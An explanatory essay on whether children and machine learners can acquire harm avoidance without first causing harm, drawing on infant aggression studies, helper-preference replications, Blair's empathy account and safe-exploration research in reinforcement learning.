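# Whether learners can acquire harm avoidance without first causing harm

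## What the question asks

Harm avoidance means refraining from acts because they would harm others. Most people acquire it in the first years of life, largely through dealings with parents, siblings and playmates. Engineers who build autonomous machines want them to have it too. Developmental psychologists study how children acquire it, and machine learning researchers study whether a program can behave safely while it is still learning. Both groups face the question of whether a learner can acquire harm avoidance without first harming someone.

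Two ordinary cases suggest different answers. When a breastfed baby with new teeth bites its mother, she startles and takes the baby off the breast. According to Contemporary Pediatrics, a periodical for children's doctors, this kind of biting usually stops soon afterwards, so the baby learned not to bite by first biting. In contrast, an adult making coffee for a friend has learned not to put poison in the cup, even though she has never poisoned anyone and has probably never seen a poisoning.

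### Harm and causing harm

Harm is a setback to someone's welfare, such as pain, injury, distress or loss, whether or not anyone intended it. The word "setback" implies a comparison. *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) sets out the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person overall if it makes things go worse for that person than they would otherwise have gone.

The comparison matters for learning because outcomes alone can hide a harm. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so the survival rate is the same. The first treatment kills nobody, but half of the patients killed by the second, a tenth of all patients, would have lived without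 it. A doctor who had given both treatments to thousands of people and counted only the survivors could not tell which treatment does harm.

The simple comparison gives doubtful results in some cases. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a military drone that mistakenly bombs a refugee camp when a rebel group was about to kill everyone in it. The refugees end up no worse off than they would have been, but most people would say that the drone harmed them. Beckers and his co-authors therefore count an act as harmful when it causes an outcome below a default level of welfare. They accept that people will disagree about the right default, for example when a doctor ends the life of a patient in great pain. A bite and a poisoned coffee count as harms on any of these accounts.

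A learner causes harm when its own act makes another worse off. An act that somebody blocks does not count, and neither does one that the learner only simulates or imagines. *Preserved intention understanding during moral judgments in schizophrenia* reproduces a story from a standard test of moral judgement that illustrates the distinction. Grace puts a white powder in her friend's coffee. In the first version, the powder is sugar and she thinks it is sugar. In the second, it is poison but she thinks it is sugar, and the friend dies. In the third, it is sugar but she thinks it is poison, and the friend is fine. In the fourth, it is poison and she knows it, and the friend dies. Grace causes harm only in the second and fourth versions. She may be a worse person in the third version, where she means to poison her friend, than in the second, where she is careless. But in the third she hurts nobody,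 so whatever she learns from the episode she learns without causing harm.

Harm also differs from error and rule-breaking. A learner that takes a wrong turning or loses a game has made an error, but usually no one is worse off. In *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, Dahl (2016) sorted the misdeeds of children between 14 and 24 months into three kinds: those that made a mess or caused inconvenience, such as spilling; those that endangered the child, such as climbing on furniture; and acts like hitting, biting and kicking. Mothers forbid all three, but only the last kind is directed at another person's body. Psychologists often call it aggression, but Dahl prefers "acts of force" because "aggression" implies an intent to hurt, which The Psychologist reports him saying is difficult or impossible to assess in infants.

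### Recognising, judging and refraining

Avoiding harm involves recognising that an act is harmful, judging that it should not be done, and refraining from it. A learner can do one of these without doing the next.

Children recognise distress before they judge that causing it is wrong. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most children first try to comfort people in distress before their second birthday. By their third, children clearly judge that hitting is wrong because it hurts. Between those ages, a child may pat a crying brother without having a settled view about hitting him. Dahl and Killen (2018), in *A Developmental Perspective on the Origins of Morality in Infancy*, warn against reading moral judgement into infant behaviour that merely resembles the moral behaviour of older children.

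A person can have judgement without restraint. Zero to Three, an American early-childhood organisation, tells parents that a child of two and a half may be able to state a rule but still lack the impulse control to follow it. Adults, too, can act differently from how they say they would. *What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which 20 people each received £20 and could spend up to £1 on each of 20 trials to weaken or cancel an electric shock to someone they had just met. Any money left at the end could grow to as much as £200. A separate group of 26 only read about the situation and said what they would do. In that group, 7% said they would keep any money at the other person's expense, and the average amount they said they would keep was £1.53. Everyone in the first group kept some money, and the average was £12.52. The written version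 offered a single all-or-nothing choice, which may explain part of the gap, though probably not most of it.

A learner can also show restraint without recognising harm. The nursing baby who stops biting may have learned only that biting ends the meal. If so, the baby is not yet avoiding harm, because the mother's pain is not part of its reason for stopping. The example may therefore not show that causing harm teaches harm avoidance. Similarly, a machine that stops doing something because its trainers penalised it may not have learned to avoid harm.

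### Where the evidence can come from

A learner can find out that an act is harmful in at least seven ways, and they differ in who pays for the lesson.

| Source of evidence | Example | Who is worse off |
|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | A child bites a playmate, who cries | The playmate |
| Being harmed | A playmate bites the child | The learner |
| Seeing others harmed | The child watches one playmate bite another | A third party |
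| Being told | A parent explains that bleach is poisonous | Nobody now, though someone may have been once |
| Being stopped | A parent catches the child's raised hand | Nobody, if the parent is quick |
| Simulating or imagining | A trainee pilot crashes a flight simulator | Nobody |
| Inheriting a prior | A robot helicopter leaves the workshop with a built-in routine for avoiding collisions | Nobody, if its designers foresaw the danger |

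Being told includes reading, and philosophers call both testimony. A prior is whatever a learner brings to a task before experiencing it, whether inborn, built in or learned earlier.

Children usually learn from more than one of these sources at once. Dahl points out that a child who falls off a couch or touches a hot heater feels the consequence immediately and grows wary, whereas a child who hits someone feels little, because the other person feels the pain. The child needs signals from other people, such as a cry or a sharp "no", to grasp that hitting is wrong. So even when a child causes harm, much of the lesson comes from watching and from being told. Dahl adds that parents can put a gate across the stairs but have no equivalent for hitting, which is possible whenever the child is near another person. That is a good practical reason why so many children hit first and learn afterwards,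 but it doesn't settle whether they had to hit in order to learn.

### The argument for necessity

The case for thinking that they had to runs as follows.

1. To avoid an act as harmful, a learner needs evidence that the act is harmful.
2. Only doing the act, or one like it, gives that evidence.
3. So the learner must do harm before it can avoid harm.

The first premise is hard to dispute, provided that "evidence" covers everything in the table, including priors. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which amounts to the knowledge claim that a learner cannot know an act is harmful until it has done that act or a similar one.

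The answer depends on what "similar" means. If it means another act of the same kind, the woman making coffee refutes the claim, since she knows about poison and has poisoned no one. If it means any act that ever hurt anybody, a bite in infancy might count as her preparation for not poisoning people, and the claim becomes very hard to test on humans, because nearly all of them have bitten or hit someone. Infants who hit and bite do typically grow into children who condemn most violence, but we would see the same thing if the hitting had taught them nothing and their parents had taught them everything. Machines allow a cleaner test in one respect, since their builders can keep a record of what the machines have done.

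The second premise is close to true for a purely model-free learner. Psychologists and computer scientists distinguish model-free learning, which attaches values to actions purely by trial and error, from model-based learning, which builds a picture of how the world works and consults it before acting. Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, illustrate the difference with a journey home from work. A model-based traveller who finds the road blocked can plan another route, while a purely model-free one must already have tried each route. They also note that people easily learn to avoid harmful actions whose results they have never experienced, which a purely model-free learner could not do.

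Their experiment nonetheless partly supports the other side. Thirty-six adults chose between pictures that led, with shifting probabilities, to painful shocks for themselves or for a stranger. On a scale from 0 (pure trial and error) to 1 (pure planning), participants scored 0.55 when the shocks were their own and 0.45 when they were the stranger's. They relied more on trial and error when the stranger would be shocked, mainly by dropping a choice after it had led to a shock. But these adults already knew that shocks hurt. They were learning which picture led to one, which is less than learning that hurting people is bad.

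A learner may cause harm and still not learn how to avoid it. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), on machines that learn from their own disasters, stresses how hard it is to identify which act caused the disaster. A car crash is easy to detect, but the decision that made it unavoidable may have come many steps earlier. The doctor, too, cannot tell two treatments apart by counting survivors. It seems that a learner needs some grasp of cause and effect before it can learn much from its own harmful acts.

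A defender of necessity can give up the knowledge claim and instead make the motivation claim, that learners who know an act is harmful will not reliably refrain from it until they have caused harm themselves. On this view, a toddler who can recite the rule still lacks the experience of having made somebody cry. The motivation claim could be true even if testimony supplies all the knowledge anyone needs, so an argument against one claim does not refute the other.

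The shock experiment by FeldmanHall and her co-authors shows how little a stated principle can weigh against money, but it is weak support for the claim because participants in the real version also saw the harm they seemed to be causing. They watched a film of the other person's hand reacting each time they let a shock through. (The films were recordings, though the participants believed they were live.) They had every reason to think they were repeatedly causing pain, and they still kept more than half the money on average. Cushman, Gray and colleagues provide evidence against the claim in *Simulating Murder*. They had adults perform pretend acts of violence, such as firing a fake gun in the experimenter's face. The participants' blood vessels constricted even though they knew the acts were harmless, and presumably few of them had ever shot anyone. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance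 on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* adopts one possible explanation, that the aversion is a residue of model-free learning from acts that once turned out badly. Past experience would then still be necessary, but this does not settle whose experience it has to be.

### How machines learn, and why their first mistakes matter

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent takes actions and receives a numerical score, the reward, for how well things are going. The agent's policy is its way of choosing an action in each situation, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. The reward covers only what the designers put into it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, and nothing in its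 reward discourages it from doing so again. Much like Dahl's toddler, who feels nothing when he hits, the robot needs somebody else to supply the signal that it should stop.

Such an agent improves partly through exploration, which means taking actions with uncertain results in order to learn from them. Simple agents explore by acting at random or by treating anything they have not tried as promising. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) estimated that a standard game-playing agent of the time made around a million catastrophic mistakes in training, such as jumping off a cliff. *Trial without Error* (2017) observes that researchers do not mind such mistakes, because a game character's death has no real consequences. By the definition above, these deaths are errors but cause no harm, though the same method could cause harm if it controlled a car.

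Language models, the programs behind chatbots, first learn to predict a very large body of text, piece by piece, in a stage called pretraining. Later training, called fine-tuning, uses chosen examples or rewards to shape how the model behaves. By the time fine-tuning begins, the model has processed many descriptions of poisonings without poisoning anyone. Those descriptions give it a prior, or set of starting expectations, for everything it learns next.

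Some researchers have proposed raising machines as people raise children. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, described one such plan by Steunebrink, in which an agent would grow "from baby beginnings" and gradually learn sound values through experience. A toddler who hits someone usually does little harm, because the blow is weak, the other person is mostly bigger, and an adult is usually close enough to step in. A machine that controls an industrial process has none of these limits, and Amodei and his co-authors warn that it can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

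Learning theory calls harm that cannot be repaired a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, observe that most learning algorithms with formal guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable, and essentially work by trying everything. Without that assumption the agent is stuck, because an action it has never tried could lead to paradise or disaster, in the terms of *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025). *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* has the more modest aim that the agent never repeat a catastrophic mistake, so the agent still has to make each mistake once before it learns to avoid it.

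Amodei and his co-authors were more hopeful about prevention. They wrote that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and that it takes very little prior knowledge to see which is safer. They listed several substitutes for dangerous exploration, including simulators, recordings of experts at work, and a human who checks risky actions beforehand. Each has limits. A human checker may be too slow or have too many actions to check. Because simulators leave things out, the researchers expected that some exploration in the real world would probably always be necessary.

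## What infants and toddlers do before they judge harm to be wrong

Young children also explore in the real world, and their exploration includes other people. They first use force against others around the middle of their first year, according to Dahl and Martinez in *Theoretical Implications of a Joint Look at Early Prosocial and Aggressive Tendencies*, a commentary on research into how infants help and hit. They use force more often during the second year, and most often some time after their second birthday. Most children have therefore used force for about two years before they judge, around their third birthday, that hitting is wrong.

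### How many children use force

Lorber, Del Vecchio and colleagues (2019), in *Normative Trends in Physically Aggressive Behavior*, asked 477 American mothers of children aged 6 to 24 months about nine acts against other people, such as kicking, scratching and pulling hair, and about hurting animals. The mothers reported that 94% of the children had done at least one of these things in the past month. With age, pulling hair became less common and pushing and kicking became more common, while hitting increased until about 18 to 20 months and then declined.

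Alink and colleagues (2006) studied children from 10 to 50 months old and called the overall pattern the early childhood aggression curve, which rises through the second year. *Modeling trajectories of physical aggression from infancy to pre-school age* puts the usual peak at about two to three years, followed by a steep decline. This is later than the peak for hitting in the American survey, perhaps because kicking and pushing were still increasing when hitting had begun to fall.

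Other studies give much lower figures. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* (Hay, Paine and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of 572 families in Québec in which parents said that 15% of 17-month-olds hit other people and fewer than 1% did so often. It also cites five observational studies of a total of 323 toddlers, half of whom hit or pushed another child and more than 70% of whom tugged at another child's toy. *Known Risk Factors for Violence Predict 12-Month-Old Infants' Aggressiveness With Peers* reports on 271 British one-year-olds whom psychologists watched at simulated birthday parties. *Why Does a Baby Strike Out in Anger?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reported that aggression at this age was the exception.

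The figures differ mainly because the researchers counted different things. Lorber and colleagues asked about ten kinds of act against anyone in the child's life, including parents and pets. The Québec figure covers only hitting, and the birthday parties showed only how infants treat their peers. The length of the period studied also matters. A child who hits about once in every ten waking hours has only a one-in-five chance of hitting during a two-and-a-half-hour visit, but is almost certain to hit within a month.

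The monthly figure is the relevant one for the argument that causing harm is necessary, since that argument requires only that a child has caused harm at some point. Not every swipe hurts, so somewhat fewer than 94% of the children will have harmed someone that month. Still, probably few children reach the age of three without hurting anybody.

### Hitting without provocation

Dahl's *Infants' unprovoked acts of force toward others* reports two studies of children between 11 and 24 months, which tested the common explanation that toddlers hit because they get angry and can't yet control their anger. In one study, Dahl asked 74 mothers to describe a recent time their child had harmed someone. Jarrett's *Most acts of aggression by toddlers are unprovoked* (2015) reports that about three quarters of the acts were unprovoked and that the children showed no sign of distress. Most of the others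 were provoked, for example by a sibling who had taken a toy.

Mothers may remember unprovoked attacks better than routine fights over toys, so for the other study Dahl filmed 26 children at home for two and a half hours at a time, when they were 14, 19 and 24 months old. A few families dropped out before the last visit. An act of force counted as provoked if someone had just held the child back, hit them or refused them something. Of all the acts of force, 49% were unprovoked, 43% were provoked and 8% were accidents.

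*Mothers' orientations to infants' moral, prudential, and pragmatic transgressions*, Dahl's (2014) doctoral dissertation on the same families, reports 172 acts of force in the films, nearly one an hour. All 22 children who completed the three visits used force at least once, and 18 of them did so deliberately and without provocation. The children showed negative emotion in 36% of the provoked acts but in none of the unprovoked ones, so anger cannot explain all of the acts.

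Dahl calls most of the unprovoked acts "explorative force", in which the child seems to be trying to get attention or find out what will happen. One mother told him that her 18-month-old daughter would suddenly get excited during play and give her parents "a big whack in our face". A smaller group were "miscalibrated force", in which the child probably meant to do something harmless but did it too hard, like a toddler who tries to stroke the dog and hits it over the head. Children whose mothers described them as quick to show pleasure used more unprovoked force, which also suggests that much of it was play.

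Explorative force, such as hitting a parent to see what happens, is probably the best evidence from infancy that children learn about harm by causing it. A learning machine explores in much the same way. But a calm face shows only that a child is not upset, which doesn't establish that the child is exploring. Dahl also admits that researchers know relatively little about why infants hit people who have done nothing to them.

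The children's use of unprovoked force rose and then fell slightly, which fits the idea that children learn from it. They averaged 0.85 unprovoked acts per visit at 14 months, 1.42 at 19 months and 1.27 at 24 months. Dahl suggests that the fall may mean they were beginning to acquire a norm against harming others. But the fall is small and has other possible explanations. Two-year-olds control their hands better than 19-month-olds do, and they can get attention by talking.

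Meanwhile, provoked force kept rising, from 0.69 acts per visit to 1.13 and then 1.32. If the children were learning that hitting hurts, this did not yet stop them from hitting when they were angry. We would expect this if recognising harm and holding back from it develop separately. It also gives the motivation claim little support, since these children had plenty of experience of causing harm.

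Dahl calculates that a child who is awake for ten hours a day would commit about 35 unprovoked acts of force a week. This is probably too high for a typical child, because every family in the study had an older child under eight at home and each visit included a mealtime, when mothers and toddlers are especially likely to come into conflict. But even at a fraction of this rate, a child would have hundreds of opportunities to learn from hitting before the age of three.

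### How mothers respond

How much a child can learn from these opportunities depends largely on how other people react, because a child who hits does not feel the victim's pain. Mothers did not intervene in 78 of the 172 acts of force that Dahl filmed, sometimes because they were in another room. The victim may still have cried or hit back.

Mothers did intervene in the other 94 incidents, and in 26 more where the child had not yet hurt anybody. Dahl's study of mothers' insistence classes these 120 incidents as "moral harm" and compares them with 699 incidents of danger to the child and 1,042 of mess or inconvenience. The three groups total 1,861 incidents, or about ten an hour.

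| | Force against others | Danger to the child | Mess or inconvenience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 120 | 699 | 1,042 |
| Child had completed an act before the mother stepped in | 33% | 7% | 10% |
| Share of the mother's commands that were direct | 90% | 76% | 73% |
| Mother tried to distract the child | 4% | 11% | 11% |
| Mother gave way or compromised | 3% | 7% | 10% |
| Child complied at once | 59% | 42% | 46% |
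| Child protested | 3% | 5% | 7% |

The higher completion rate for force supports Dahl's point that parents find hitting hard to prevent. Even so, in two thirds of these incidents the mother first intervened before the child had completed a single act. Many of the children still made forceful contact, but in 26 of the 120 incidents, roughly one in five, the child did not. In those incidents, the child learned whatever they did about harm without having hurt anyone.

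Mothers were also firmer when children used force against others. They were more likely to say "Don't hit your brother" than "Let's not hit each other". When the child became upset, mothers softened their response in only 8% of cases involving force, compared with 41% of those involving danger to the child and 51% of those involving a mess. The severity of the possible injuries does not explain the difference, because coders rated the dangers children posed to themselves as worse, on average, than those they posed to others.

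Mothers gave a reason for their intervention in 41% of all incidents. When they gave one for an incident involving force, they mentioned harm to another person 63% of the time, as in "That'll hurt your sister". They hardly ever mentioned it in other incidents. The child probably doesn't understand some of this. Dahl cites research in which infants early in their second year understood only 30 to 40% of simple requests for objects. A firm tone and a hand on the arm are easier to understand, and he thinks they may draw the child's attention to what the blow did to the other person.

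The children obeyed more readily when the incident involved force, even when the mother had not physically restrained them. Perhaps they already saw hitting as more serious or were responding to a firmer mother. Obedience also doesn't always last. One mother said her 21-month-old son bit her on the shoulder as she lifted him out of the bath, although she had told him not to bite "over and over again". He had presumably bitten before, so neither experience nor instruction had stopped him.

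These were mostly well-educated Californian families, and parents elsewhere respond differently. Dahl mentions Inuit families who rarely corrected very young children explicitly, and low-income American mothers who encouraged toddlers to hit back but not to hit without provocation. If children in all these settings come to condemn unprovoked hitting, the Californian mothers' insistence may be helpful but not essential.

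### Whether infants prefer helpers before they hit

Some psychologists, called nativists, think an aversion to harm is at least partly inborn. They argue that infants evaluate harmful acts negatively before they have had enough experience to learn to do so. If they are right, the knowledge claim is false for humans, because the inborn aversion would supply what hitting is supposed to teach. Paul Bloom, a leading nativist, has interpreted infants' hitting as retaliation, but Dahl found that about half of it follows no provocation, which is hard to reconcile with that interpretation.

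The best-known evidence for the view comes from a puppet show that Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom put on for infants aged 6 and 10 months in 2007. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the show, in which a Climber puppet tries and fails to get up a steep hill. In some scenes a Helper bumps it up the hill, and in others a Hinderer bumps it down. After watching these scenes repeatedly, infants of both ages tended to reach for the Helper rather than the Hinderer. In a later experiment by Hamlin and Wynn, one puppet returned a dropped ball and another took it away. Five-month-olds reached for the puppet that returned the ball, and three-month-olds looked at that puppet longer. Children first use force at around six months, so a preference at three months would come before their first use of force.

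Researchers disagreed early on about what the infants were responding to. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* argued that the infants did not care about help. The Climber bounced when it reached the top, and infants may simply like whichever puppet they associate with the bouncing. The paper reported that changing such details easily changed the infants' preference. Hamlin then tested bouncing against a social cue, whether the Climber looked towards the top of the hill as if it wanted to get there, and found that this gaze drove the preference.

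Replications have been more damaging. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper. ManyBabies, an international consortium that runs large-scale replications of infant experiments, then organised a much bigger test. Lucca and colleagues, in *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*, tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents, using a common procedure registered in advance. Of the 567 included in the analysis, who were between five and a half and ten and a half months old, 49.34% preferred the helper, about what chance would produce.

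Hamlin was the senior author of this replication, so her side of the debate cannot easily dismiss it as the work of opponents. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* reports that Michael Frank, who founded ManyBabies, warned against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong. The consortium has also learned that testing more infants doesn't solve some problems with infant methods, according to *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. Babies have short attention spans and can do little to show what they think.

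Defenders of the preference have since tested for it with other methods. In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026), Woo, Tsang and Hamlin showed infants recorded puppet shows over the internet and measured where the infants looked. They used the dropped ball instead of the hill because an earlier review had found stronger preferences with it than with some other scenes. The 11-month-olds looked more at a puppet that always helped than at one that always hindered. Woo and his co-authors add that pooled estimates across many studies still favour the preference when they include failed replications. In *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026), an episode of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin also discussed a study in which five-day-old babies preferred to watch helping rather than hindering. According to the programme notes, though, she has recently struggled to replicate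 classic findings in her laboratory, but not online.

The preference may therefore be real, but it seems weak or easily disturbed. Woo and his co-authors found mixed results when a puppet behaved out of character once after four consistent acts, and no preference when the odd act came first. Parents and siblings both help and hinder all the time, so an infant would not learn much about them from a preference that needs perfect consistency. Infants may also be noticing relationships rather than good or bad conduct. The experiments in *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* suggest that they may take help as a sign that one character cares about another.

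Even a strong preference for helpful puppets would not show that infants restrain themselves from hurting others. Dahl notes in his dissertation that an infant who reaches for a helpful puppet has evaluated what one stranger did to another, and need not be averse to hurting people herself. He also objected that the puppet experiments had not involved physical harm, though Woo and his co-authors mention research in which infants preferred characters who protected others to characters who caused harm. An inborn preference for helpers might give infants a head start in recognising harm, but it doesn't give them harm avoidance, since they go on to hit people for another two years.

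### Whether hitting first means hitting is needed

Before their third birthday, nearly all children also fall over, get hurt by others, see people cry and hear adults say "no". All of these experiences come before the judgement that hitting is wrong, so we cannot tell from the order alone which of them produces it. Dahl thinks that children combine several kinds of evidence, including caregivers' insistence, explanations, their own pain and others' distress. A child can get any of these without hitting anyone. In the families he filmed, a toddler could learn about hitting from being hit by an older brother and from hearing what their mother said to the brother afterwards.

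Since almost every child has used force, researchers can only compare children who use more of it with children who use less. *The Role of Inhibitory Control, Attention and Vocabulary in Physical Aggression Trajectories* (van Adrichem, Huijbregts and colleagues, 2020) reports four groups among 182 children followed from 12 to 30 months, including one whose aggression stayed low and one whose aggression stayed high. Dahl, citing Smetana and colleagues (2012), notes that children also differ in how they come to tell moral rules from other rules. If children learn that harm is wrong mainly by hitting others, those who hit most should understand this before those who hardly hit.

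Even if forceful children did understand earlier, this might be because they are more outgoing. Dahl and Martinez point out that in the second year, children who use more force are no less helpful than others and are sometimes more so. The two tendencies stop occurring together only later in childhood. *If You Go Down to the Woods Today*, a study of how infants react to a staged teddy bears' picnic, notes that force in early childhood sometimes goes together with sociability. A sociable toddler hits more people, but also comforts more people, watches more quarrels and hears more explanations. To attribute earlier understanding to hitting, researchers would have to compare children who hit different amounts but had otherwise equal experience.

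Some evidence suggests that frequent hitting does not lead to restraint. According to Dahl and Martinez, children who use more force in the second half of their second year are more likely to have behaviour problems later. This counts somewhat against the view that practice teaches harm avoidance, but it doesn't show that hitting prevents children from learning. Among the British one-year-olds at the birthday parties, the more aggressive infants were more likely to have mothers who had a mood disorder in pregnancy or a history of conduct problems. Family circumstances or inherited temperament could explain both the early hitting and the later problems.

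A cleaner test would involve a child who had never been able to hit because of a motor impairment, but who could see, hear and talk normally. The knowledge claim implies that she could not know that hitting is harmful. If she judged hitting wrong at the usual age and for the usual reason, a defender of the claim could still say that she had harmed people in other ways, such as by keeping her parents awake at night, but the claim would then have little to do with hitting. A delay would be harder to interpret, because she might also have had less rough play with other children, which would give her fewer chances to see someone get hurt or to hear an adult explain why it matters.

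## Empathy: learning from another's distress

A child who could not hit anyone would still see other children get hit and hear them cry. If she finds crying unpleasant, she might come to dislike whatever causes it, and so learn to avoid hitting without ever having hit anyone. That would refute the knowledge claim. Whether this can happen depends on how people respond to distress, and on whether an onlooker learns from that response as well as the person who did the hitting does.

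### From catching distress to caring about it

Empathy means feeling or registering another's emotion in response to it. Its simplest form is emotional contagion, in which one person catches another's emotion without realising whose it is, as when one baby's crying makes the other babies in a nursery cry. Concern is a further step, in which the observer feels for the other person and wants them to be better off. Someone who feels sick at the sight of an injury and hurries away has caught the distress but shows no concern.

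Distress is contagious almost from birth. Newborns become more upset when they hear another infant cry than when they hear various comparison sounds, according to *The role of empathy in shared intentionality*.

Concern is harder to date because sources disagree about when it begins. Geraci and Franchin (2021), in *Is Defensive Behavior a Subtype of Prosocial Behaviors?*, put its first signs at about 8 months, and comforting and helping at about 14 months. They cite *Empathy development from 8 to 16 months* (2011), in which Roth-Hanania, Davidov and Zahn-Waxler studied 37 infants as they watched their mothers pretend to be in distress and saw a video of a distressed baby. Even before their first birthday, the infants showed modest signs of feeling for the other person and of trying to work out what was wrong, but they rarely tried to help until the second year. In contrast, *Developmental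 psychology*, a statement from the German university LMU, dates concern for a stranger to the second year. The LMU researchers found more of it in children whose mothers had responded sensitively to them as infants, and they conclude that children acquire concern from their caregivers. Sensitive mothers may also pass on sensitive temperaments, so the correlation doesn't establish this.

Children first use force at around six months. Infants can find crying unpleasant well before that, but they probably do not care about the person crying until after they have started to hit.

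### How a cry could teach restraint

James Blair, a psychologist who studies psychopathy, based his account of harm avoidance on animal behavior. In several social species, an animal stops attacking when its opponent makes a gesture of submission. In the 1990s Blair proposed that humans have a similar "violence inhibition mechanism", which suppresses aggression when the other person shows distress.

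A mechanism like this would stop an attack only after the victim had started to cry. In *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual*, Blair uses conditioning to explain how a child comes to hold back beforehand. Conditioning is the process by which a dog that hears a bell before every meal starts to salivate at the bell. Children find a victim's sad or frightened face unpleasant without any training. When that face repeatedly follows a blow, the child links the two, and the idea of hitting becomes unpleasant in itself. Eventually she avoids hitting even before anyone cries.

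Blair thinks that children learn to avoid harming others better from a victim's distress than from being smacked. The victim's distress is present whenever the child hurts someone, whereas a parent who smacks may be out of the room. A smacked child may also link the pain to the parent instead of to what she did. In *Putting cognition into sociopathy*, Blair and Morton (1995) wrote that there was no evidence that children become moral through punishment, and that exposure to victims works best. They added that much of this exposure happens away from parents, among other children and teachers.

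In the best-known theory of how distress teaches harm avoidance, learners do not have to cause the distress themselves. They can find another's distress unpleasant without having done anything, as the newborns show. They must also link the distress to the act that caused it, and Blair states that they can do this while "personally committing or viewing another commit" the transgression.

The person who causes distress may still learn the link between the act and the distress more easily than an onlooker does. A child who hits is usually looking at the person she hits, and knows what she has just done. A child across the room may look up only when she hears the cry, too late to see what caused it. But a child in a busy nursery has more chances to learn by watching, because she sees far more blows than she strikes.

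To avoid the act, an onlooker must also connect someone else's hitting with something she could do herself. A purely model-free learner cannot make this connection, but a child can if she sees that her brother's hitting and her own would be the same kind of act. Geraci and Franchin cite an experiment in which 10-month-olds preferred the victim of an attack to the attacker, and another in which 20-month-olds preferred puppets that defended a victim to puppets that did not. If these findings are sound, infants can hold an attack against the attacker after only watching it. But after the failed replication of the helper experiments, no one should rely on such preferences without large samples, and these experiments did not measure whether the infants then hit less. A direct test would show some toddlers a film of a child who hits and a victim who cries, show others the same film without the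 crying, and count how often each group hit people afterwards.

Even a learner who finds distress unpleasant may draw the wrong lesson from it, because the quickest way to escape a child's crying is to leave the room. The developmental psychologist Martin Hoffman included this problem in his theory, which calls the discomfort an observer catches from a victim "empathic distress". Young infants do not clearly distinguish themselves from others, so they react to another's distress as if it were their own. In the second half of the second year, at about the age when they recognise themselves in a mirror, children understand that the distress belongs to somebody else. As *Individual differences in empathy-related responses in early childhood* summarises the theory, empathic distress can then turn into compassion that moves the child to comfort the victim. In some children the distress becomes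 too strong, and their attention shifts from the victim to their own discomfort, a shift Hoffman called "egoistic drift".

Davidov and colleagues (2020), in *Caring babies*, object that Hoffman, like earlier theorists, divided a gradual development into stages. But some evidence supports his view that empathy involves more than contagion, or catching another person's emotion. *Young Children's Affective Responses to Another's Distress* reports that 60% of children showed visible emotion at a story about a child separated from a parent, but relatively few did when they saw an infant in distress. If contagion were the only process, the story and the infant should both have affected them.

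Hoffman's theory therefore requires the child to recognize that someone else is suffering, whereas in Blair's, a cry works as a punishment even if the child understands nothing about the person crying. A child can recognize suffering as a bystander, although Hoffman also gave a role to the guilt that children feel when they are to blame.

### Distress caused and distress witnessed

In *Development of Concern for Others* (1992), Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues compared how children responded to distress they had caused and distress they had only witnessed. They trained mothers to record what their children did when someone nearby was upset, and whether the child had caused it. The researchers followed the children through their second year and also staged some incidents in which an adult pretended to be hurt.

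Helping, sharing and comforting appeared between the first and second birthdays and became more frequent and more varied. The children also became more likely to make amends for distress they had caused. Their responses to distress they had caused and to distress they had not caused grew over the same year. This fits a general growth in concern better than the idea that children learn to care about distress by causing it, in which case we might expect them to respond first to their own victims and only later to other people's.

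The comparison is limited because nearly all one-year-olds have already hurt somebody, so even the bystanders in this study had probably caused distress before. Comforting people is also different from not hurting them. Dahl's toddlers hit more and more when provoked at the age when Zahn-Waxler's children were learning to comfort people, so concern evidently takes a long time to produce restraint, if it does at all.

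### Testing Blair's account on psychopathy

Blair's account predicts that people untroubled by others' distress could hurt any number of victims without learning to avoid doing so, because the distress that should teach them does not affect them. Blair believed that psychopathic people were like this. They are callous, show little remorse and commit a disproportionate share of crimes, and Blair cites evidence that sad and frightened faces produce weaker bodily reactions in them than in others.

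In 1995 Blair gave a small group of psychopathic adults the moral–conventional test, which asks whether acts such as hitting would still be wrong if no rule forbade them. As he had predicted, they failed to distinguish harmful acts from mere breaches of rules. Unexpectedly, though, they tended to call every act wrong, whatever anyone in authority said about it, as Levy (2014) points out in *Psychopaths and blame*. They treated talking in class as seriously as hitting, although people who cannot see what is bad about harm should treat both lightly. They may have wanted to appear reformed.

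Aharoni and colleagues (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, repeated the test on 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, making them choose between answers in a way that left less room for trying to look good. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but some psychopathic traits did, as did factors unrelated to psychopathy, such as IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopathic people cannot know what is morally wrong.

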